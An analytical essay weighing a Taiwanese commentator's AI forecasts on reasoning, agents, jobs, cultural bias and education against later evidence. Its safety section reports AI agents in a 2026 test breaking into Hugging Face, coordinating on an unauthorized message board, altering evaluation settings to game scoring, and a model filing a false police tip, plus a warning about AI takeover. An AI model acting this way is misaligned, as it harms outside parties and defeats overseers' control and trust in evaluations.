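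The fraction is only a figure of speech, since nobody has a list of human abilities from which to calculate a tenth. He was roughly right about the specific abilities he named, at least for the ChatGPT of 2023. A model that answers a long multiplication at once has to write the first digit before it has done any working, so it often gets easy sums right and hard ones wrong. But "no reasoning" was too strong even then, since GPT-4 could solve many school problems.

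Two changes overtook Chien's forecasts. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out its working before it answers. During training, the model makes many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. Each step of the working becomes part of the context for the next, so the model can build on it, or find a mistake and start again.

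The other change was to put the model in a loop. Software gives it a goal and some tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model writes a plan and a first command, and the software runs the command and adds the result to the next prompt. An agent may repeat this hundreds of times and change its plan along the way.

In July 2025, less than two years after the interview, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. These problems require original proofs with several steps. In 2026, AI systems proved famous conjectures that had been open for decades. Agents now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

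In Chien's defence, he left room for "other methods", and training on problems with checkable answers is different from learning to predict the next word of a web page. But the result is still a language model that writes one token at a time, and he had said such models could not reason or plan.

He has since changed his view. In the June 2026 press release from 中央社, he describes agents with strong planning and reasoning abilities. The change may have begun by April 2024, when he gave a talk at Tamkang University. According to Tamkang Times' *Dr. Lee-Feng Chien*, he credited AI with robust decision-making, which he had called difficult for ChatGPT six months before. He also called AI "destined to surpass humanity", which is hard to reconcile with nine tenths of human abilities being out of reach. However, the newspaper's English is awkward, and he may have said something milder in Chinese.

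By June 2026 Chien was placing AI's limit in the physical world instead. He argued in a talk that AI has no senses, so for the foreseeable future it can't match people at understanding physical things or interacting face to face. But in the same talk he expected AI to combine with medical robots and take over some hands-on care. The day before, he had said at a trade fair that Doraemon, the robot cat of Japanese comics, was "already on the way".

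### Taiwan's 25%

At Tamkang, Chien also called 2024 the beginning of human-machine collaboration. This is historically doubtful, because Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who lost to an IBM computer in 1997, was playing chess with a computer as his partner by 1998. Chien had earlier recommended Kasparov's book on the subject on the radio. The date is reasonable for office work. According to The FRED Blog, 28.2% of employed Americans used generative AI for work in a given week in the third quarter of 2024.

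He complained in the same talk that only 25% of Taiwan used ChatGPT. Tamkang Times doesn't give a source for the figure or say whether it covers all Taiwanese or only workers or internet users. If it means everyone, that is nearly 6 million people. In November 2023, five months before the talk, OpenAI had counted 100 million weekly users worldwide, little more than 1% of humanity. Even if many of the 6 million had tried ChatGPT only once, Taiwan was probably ahead of most countries, so the figure is poor evidence that it was falling behind. The figure is also surely out of date, because ChatGPT's weekly audience has grown twelvefold since OpenAI's count.

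### One person for a thousand

Chien's figures for 2026 are much larger. 傅 reported that at the trade fair in June, Chien said some people in Taiwan were already using agents to do the work of ten or a hundred people, and that in Silicon Valley there were cases of one person doing the work of a thousand. Chien added that a team of three with enough computing power might do the work of 300,000, or 100,000 each.

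If a share h of a job still takes a person's time and AI does the rest instantly, one person can do at most 1/h times as much as before. For one person to replace ten, h must be no more than 10%, and to replace a thousand, no more than 0.1%. At 0.1%, work that used to fill a 40-hour week must take no more than 2.4 minutes of the person's time, including any checking. That is possible for thousands of versions of an advertisement that nobody reads one by one, but hard to believe for work where someone is responsible for each result.

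A Taiwanese example in 今周刊's *出一張嘴就完工、還會自訂KPI…揭密AI代理人最強實用現場* (2026) is more modest. A food company asked the public relations agency Ogilvy to assess the risks of changing its ingredients. Gathering the information by hand used to take ten days. With AI, the team took five days to gather it, assess the risks and propose three plans. One case doesn't rule out a few extraordinary people elsewhere, but Chien's claim needs examples, and 傅's account contains none.

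In the same talk, Chien said that most Taiwanese had not yet noticed the specialist agents in finance, law and accounting but would begin to feel the change within a few months. In October, 今周刊 reported that the environment ministry was using agents. The minister, Peng Chi-ming (彭啟明), had used one to identify the listed companies involved in recycling and compare their pay and revenue with those of other firms. A minister's use of AI does not show that the public had begun to feel the change. The Ogilvy job dates from late 2025, before Chien spoke. Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅), who teaches AI at National Taiwan University, told the magazine that the age when everyone has an agent was "about to arrive". Chien's forecast may still come true, since "a few months" has no clear end.

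### Forecasts that are not yet due

Chien told the trade fair that Gartner expects AI to act as a go-between in 90% of purchases between businesses by 2028. This could mean anything from a chatbot that compares suppliers, which would be fairly easy to achieve, to an agent that places the order, which would require companies to trust it with their money. He also repeated a common industry forecast that inference will be the main use of computing power by 2030.

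The warning that Taiwan's opportunity won't wait five years is Chien's own. The five years end in 2031, but he didn't say how anyone could tell that the opportunity had gone, and in the same talk he spoke of a "golden decade", so the warning works better as advice to hurry than as a prediction.

The next day, at the medical university, he repeated a prediction by technology industry leaders that within four years every child will be able to call up a tutor as clever as Einstein or Newton. The best models are already far better than most human tutors at solving set mathematics problems. Whether every child has such a tutor by 2030 depends more on prices, devices and schools than on the models' ability.

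Chien also expected AI simulations to cut drug development from ten years to five or less. Simulation can help chemists find a promising molecule and predict whether it is poisonous. But trials on people usually take six or seven of those ten years, because doctors have to wait to see how patients respond. Even if AI eliminated all the other work, at least six years would remain. To reach five, companies would also have to run shorter trials, perhaps by choosing patients better, and regulators would have to accept the results.

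## What he expects to last and what he discounts

In the 2023 radio interview that 台灣事實查核教育基金會 published, Chien predicted that AI would first change jobs in the fields whose work is most complete on the web. He put programming first because programmers publish so much code, then marketing because companies want everyone to read their advertising, and then customer service because much of it takes place on websites. He thought people who deal with others face to face or make physical things were safer, and advised listeners to get more sun.

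### Jobs affected and jobs replaced

The early evidence fits his list. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, including programming and customer service, had fallen 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. Chien had also said that AI would hit junior staff in law and medicine harder than their seniors, because juniors prepare the material that seniors check.

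But Chien insisted that AI would affect far more jobs than it replaced, and that Taiwan should worry about running out of people, not about unemployment. Taiwan does have a shortage, and births fell from about 305,000 in 2000 to about 135,000 in 2024. Still, a shortage of workers doesn't protect every worker. By Chien's own rule, AI is weakest at physical work, and a copywriter who loses a job to AI can't fill a hospital's nursing vacancy without retraining.

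American evidence from 2026 also makes his distinction between affecting jobs and replacing them less clear. Silicon Valley's technology companies cut 7,295 jobs in the first half of the year, nearly as many as in all of 2025, according to 商傳媒's *矽谷上半年科技業裁員逾7千人* (2026). Meta accounted for almost half of the cuts. Yet local unemployment in June was only about 3.9%, and many of those who left found work in start-ups or health care. The count comes mainly from legal notices of large layoffs, so it misses smaller ones.

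Layoffs are also the smaller part of the change. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) on a November study by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labour market. The study found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, mostly because firms had hired fewer people. If a firm gives five programmers better tools and leaves a sixth post empty, no one has lost a job to AI, but there is one fewer job. Chien's "affected, not replaced" can be true of all five programmers even though a graduate who applied for the sixth post was not hired.

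It is unclear how much of the gap AI caused. The study lists AI only as a possible cause, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. White-collar employment began to fall in the spring of 2023, before AI agents could do much. But 商傳媒 reported in July that the institute's chief economist, Gad Levanon, sees a shift towards more output from fewer people spreading to other professions.

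According to the Taipei Times, Chien said in March 2024 that Taiwan's manufacturing economy had so far absorbed the impact of AI, which had hurt economies with more knowledge-based jobs. By 2026 he seems to have been less reassured by this. A 數位時代 headline on his views contrasts Silicon Valley, where layoffs have created a sense of crisis, with Taiwan, where firms don't lay people off, and suggests that Taiwan may be like a frog in slowly heating water.

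### Why 80 becomes a pass

Chien's best-known argument about work uses the marks of a Taiwanese exam, where 60 is a pass. A student who types the teacher's question into ChatGPT and hands in the answer gets 60, he says. But every classmate can do that, so the teacher expects more. A student who questions the model further and finds a better answer may reach 80, and that becomes the new pass. A specialist with 81 is then hard to tell from everyone else with 80, so anyone who wants to stand out has to reach 90.

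There is good evidence that AI helps less skilled workers more than highly skilled ones. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 14% more problems an hour on average. New and less skilled agents improved by 34%, while the most experienced barely gained. This would make sense if the assistant passes on what good agents already know.

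The step from 80 to 90 is harder to defend, because customers don't grade work the way teachers do. Someone who wants a routine rental contract may be happy with an 80 if it costs almost nothing. A 90 earns more only when the client can see the difference and cares about it, as in a lawsuit. The machine's score also won't stay at 60, since models have improved a great deal since 2023. If a model scores 90 unaided, by the same reasoning a specialist would have to score near 100 to be useful.

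He has partly changed his advice. In 2023 he told people who couldn't reach 90 to become "T-shaped", with one speciality and broad knowledge around it, or "π-shaped", with two specialities. In June 2026, according to 中央社, he said one speciality was no longer enough, because AI now lets engineers design graphics and marketing managers write code. In his October 2026 column he said he expects skill at learning new tools to stop setting people apart within three to five years, because it only helps them catch up. He thinks creativity will set people apart for longer because it is much rarer. He guesses that 20 people in 100 learn very well but only one or two in several thousand are creative. If he is right about how rare it is, most workers can't rely on being creative.

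In the column, Chien also raises the hardest problem for the 90 argument, which is how anyone will become senior if firms stop hiring beginners. People usually reach 90 by doing years of work worth 60 and 80 while someone corrects them, and AI is now taking over that work. Chien proposes turning schools into simulated workplaces, with projects instead of chapters from the first year of primary school and problems that pupils choose themselves. Simulation can provide practice and feedback, as it does for pilots. But pupils will still need a firm to hire them, just as pilots need an airline, and any single firm has little reason to train a beginner whom a rival can poach.

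### Lawyers, doctors and accountants

At the trade fair in June 2026 Chien was blunter. "All the 師 have taken a heavy blow," he said, in 傅's account, using the character for "master" that ends the Chinese words for lawyer, doctor and accountant. Companies often buy financial, legal and accounting services from outside, so a company with a good agent needs fewer human advisers. But he thought the professionals who stayed would handle more work and earn more. A law firm that trained its own legal model would become a software company, with its remaining lawyers as managers.

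This does revise his earlier view. In 2023 he had already named lawyers and doctors, but he expected lawyers to earn less from contracts, because they bill by the hour and AI would cut the hours. Both outcomes are possible, depending on what happens to prices and demand. Take ten lawyers who charge NT$5,000 an hour, roughly the rate Chien mentioned, and each spend ten hours on a contract:

10 contracts × NT$50,000 = NT$500,000, or NT$50,000 per lawyer

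Suppose AI cuts the work to two hours. If the lawyers keep their hourly rate, a contract brings in only NT$10,000, as Chien feared in 2023. Now suppose they charge NT$20,000 per contract instead, and the lower price doubles demand. Each lawyer can write five contracts in ten hours, so four lawyers are enough:

20 contracts × NT$20,000 = NT$400,000, or NT$100,000 per lawyer

The four lawyers who still have work earn twice as much, and the other six have none. This illustrates Chien's 2026 prediction, but it requires the price of legal work to fall more slowly than the hours it takes. The six unemployed lawyers, with the same software, would try to undercut the four. According to 中央社, Chien himself said the day after his trade-fair speech that pricing for high-end white-collar services was collapsing, and he cited Morgan Stanley as having sharply reduced its analyst teams. If prices collapse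 fully, the lawyers who still have work will be busier without earning more. Licences, reputation and legal responsibility for mistakes may keep prices up for longer in law and medicine than in financial analysis.

Demand can also grow enough to keep everyone employed. In 2023, Chien gave reading X-rays as an example of exposed work. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. But Deena Mousa reported in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) that American radiologists' average pay had risen 48% in ten years and that hospitals were offering a record number of training places. Radiologists do much besides reading scans, and hospitals order more scans when reading gets faster.

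Chien was less harsh on doctors when he spoke to them at the medical university. He said AI would first take over paperwork, then act as a "virtual case manager" that follows patients and their medicines. Because AI makes occasional errors, doctors must keep their critical judgment, and he thought no algorithm could achieve empathy. But he doubted that existing hospitals could reform themselves. He suggested that leading hospitals build a separate, almost entirely virtual hospital within five years, run by doctors, not programmers, with only about 1% of patients there in person.

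### The same answer for everyone

When the radio host asked about ChatGPT's weaknesses in 2023, Chien listed errors, old data and bias. He said the problem he cared most about, which few people noticed, was that people all over the world who ask the same question get the same answer, the one Americans want. He had called this "outsourcing the national brain" in a talk to a national security body.

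"The same answer" is too strong, since a model's output is partly random and depends on details in the prompt. But researchers have found the American lean. In *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024), Yan Tao and colleagues asked five OpenAI models questions from international surveys of values. The models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When the prompt asked them to answer as someone from a particular country, the newer models' answers moved closer to that country's real answers in 71% to 81% of cases. So Chien's advice to tell ChatGPT that you live in Taiwan usually helps, but few people will think of it every time.

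The effect extends to what people write themselves. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha asked 118 people in India and the United States to write about subjects such as food and festivals. When an AI suggested words as they typed, the Indians wrote more like the Americans. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser found that writers who received story ideas from GPT-4 wrote stories that readers liked better but that were more similar to one another. Each writer has good reason to accept the ideas, so the loss of variety is hard to prevent.

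Chien's historical comparison is weaker. He says that about a thousand languages once had a written form, that Microsoft supported only forty or so, and that more than 900 written languages therefore vanished. But people can write in a language that Windows doesn't use for its menus, and many do. Modern software can also display far more scripts than early PCs could. Chien is right, however, that languages are being lost in the digital age. András Kornai estimated in *Digital Language Death* (2013) that fewer than 5% of the world's languages would make the move to digital use. Kornai's explanation has more to do with young speakers choosing another language online than with which languages one company supports.

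Chien wants Taiwan to have its own models for law and education above all. He joked that someone in Taiwan who has a car accident and follows American law might as well change passports. For legal facts, a chatbot with web search is now a simpler solution than a local model, because Taiwan publishes its statutes online. The chatbot can still mix up jurisdictions, but a lawyer can check which statute it used. The case for a local model is stronger in education, because a history lesson can't be looked up in a single database entry. Chien didn't think Taiwan had to build such a model from scratch, and suggested fine-tuning or prompting an existing one. If Taiwan had no model for education in three to five years, he said, people might as well give up and learn English. The three-year mark passed in October 2026. Taiwan's science council has its adapted model, and the education ministry's learning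 website has an AI study companion, but children can reach ChatGPT just as easily.

He also worries that people will lose the habit of reading when they can ask for a summary. He thinks those who rely most on AI may end up with fewer opinions of their own, and that what matters is whether they ask questions or just take the answer. An experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students supports him, although it tested mathematics and not reading. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues reported in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024) that students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better than classmates without AI during practice, but 17% worse once they lost access to it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the harm. Chien had described that design in 2023, saying that even the cleverest ChatGPT must not give a child the answer at once. In June 2026 he added a simple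 safeguard for homework, suggesting that students be questioned aloud about it the next day.

### Planes, chess and the power plug

Chien is much less worried that AI will defeat humanity. He gave three reasons on the radio, starting with aviation. He said American regulators had once predicted a hundred crashes a year, tightened the rules, and made flying safe. He may have been thinking of a 1990s Boeing forecast that an airliner would crash almost every week by 2015 unless accident rates fell. Rates did fall, in large part because of strict rules.

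Aviation shows that a dangerous technology can become safe, but it took decades of investigators learning from each crash. Learning from accidents works if each accident is limited and the machine doesn't interfere with the investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents gave regulators a reason to doubt the second condition. During a cybersecurity test, they broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI, five agents also ran commands on the company's research computers and changed the evaluation's settings.

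His second reason comes from Kasparov's book *Deep Thinking*, which persuaded him that people should use machines instead of fighting them. For some years after Kasparov lost to a computer at chess, a person with a computer could beat a computer alone, but today's chess programs are so strong that a human partner adds little. It is some comfort that people still enjoy chess, but a chess program could never act outside the game.

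His third point is that AI can't run if people switch it off, so he said they should never give it nuclear fusion. His joke implies that an AI in control of its own power supply would be dangerous. But people also have to notice a problem before they can respond by switching the AI off. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the company took two months to detect and report it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). And no one person or company can switch off an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied.

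Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of models from human feedback, told a Toronto audience in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported the talk in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Christiano worries that training rewards high scores instead of real help, so models learn to game the grading. At the same event, Hinton said that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control. METR's account fits Christiano's mechanism well, since the agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

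There is still a case for Chien's view. The agents' actions were aimed at marks, not power, and Anthropic was able to cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations after it found incidents of its own. California has sued OpenAI, and the European Union has been able to restrict general-purpose models since August. This resembles the early stages of aviation safety. Chien also never said that AI would be safe without laws. His mistake was to assume that because people can make laws and switch machines off, they would always do so in time. That was easier to believe in 2023, when ChatGPT could only answer. Two years later, in 台灣事實查核中心's *1%使用者擁99%資源?*, he was still urging society not to let most people come to see AI as an enemy, because it could give even the poorest child hope.

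### Which agents pay

Chien is also sceptical about some of the commercial excitement, including the excitement over consumer agents, which he expects to pay off later than agents for highly paid office work. Tokens are expensive even for rich companies. 商傳媒 reported in July that Meta, Amazon and the chip company Cerebras had encouraged AI use by displaying how much their employees used it, but that firms were cutting back on such encouragement because of the expense. Cheaper models could quickly make consumer agents affordable, so the order Chien predicts is more certain than the length of the delay.

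He makes a similar distinction about one-person companies, in which a founder works with agents and no employees. According to 數位時代, he said in November that 19 of 100 companies chosen in 2026 by Y Combinator, a Californian start-up programme, were one-person companies. Chien thinks they suit only Silicon Valley, which sells to the whole world and has many specialist firms to support a lone founder. Taiwanese companies that sell worldwide mostly need hardware, which requires a team.

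The point about hardware is sound, since a person can't build and test a server with prompts alone. His point about software is less convincing. In 2023 he praised software as one of the few ways to serve the whole world without leaving home, with few people and high incomes. And if agents can replace outside lawyers and accountants, as he said in June, a founder in Taipei should need Silicon Valley's specialists less than before. Finding customers and investors is a better reason to be in Silicon Valley. His advice to Taiwanese software companies is more practical. According to a 2026 數位時代 headline, he told them to get out of the small markets in food, clothing, housing and transport and solve problems on the scale of TSMC's.

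He also doesn't think selling hardware is enough for Taiwan as a whole. At the medical university he called hardware profits only an entry ticket. He expects the larger growth to come when hospitals, factories and other industries build AI into their own work. In his second radio interview, which 台灣事實查核中心 reported, he had also argued for moving from manufacturing to software and services. When the pandemic kept TSMC's engineers away from its Nanjing factory, he said, they managed it remotely and its output of good chips improved.

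His warning that shovels won't sell if the miners go broke comes close to the argument about an AI bubble, though he meant it as a condition for suppliers, not a forecast of a crash. The economist 林忠正 (2026), in *AI 技術革命 會因資本過度投資而泡沫化嗎？*, put the danger in figures. The big cloud companies were raising their capital spending by 60% or more, while their cloud revenue grew by 15% to 28%. Amazon alone planned to spend $200 billion in a year. Chien's best example of agents that pay, those for finance, had an estimated worldwide market of $2.45 billion in 2026:

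2.45 ÷ 200 ≈ 1.2%

Finance is only one industry, and the cloud companies have many other sources of income, but the miners still have a long way to go. 科技新報's *與網路泡沫不同，專家：當前問題是獲利泡沫* (2026) reports a Wall Street analyst's view that the bubble is in profits, not share prices. Suppliers' earnings look solid while customers keep building, but could fall sharply once demand returns to normal and leaves too much capacity. Taiwan's chip and server makers would be among the first hurt. Taiwanese hospitals and factories that had learned to use AI might benefit, because spare capacity would make computing cheaper.
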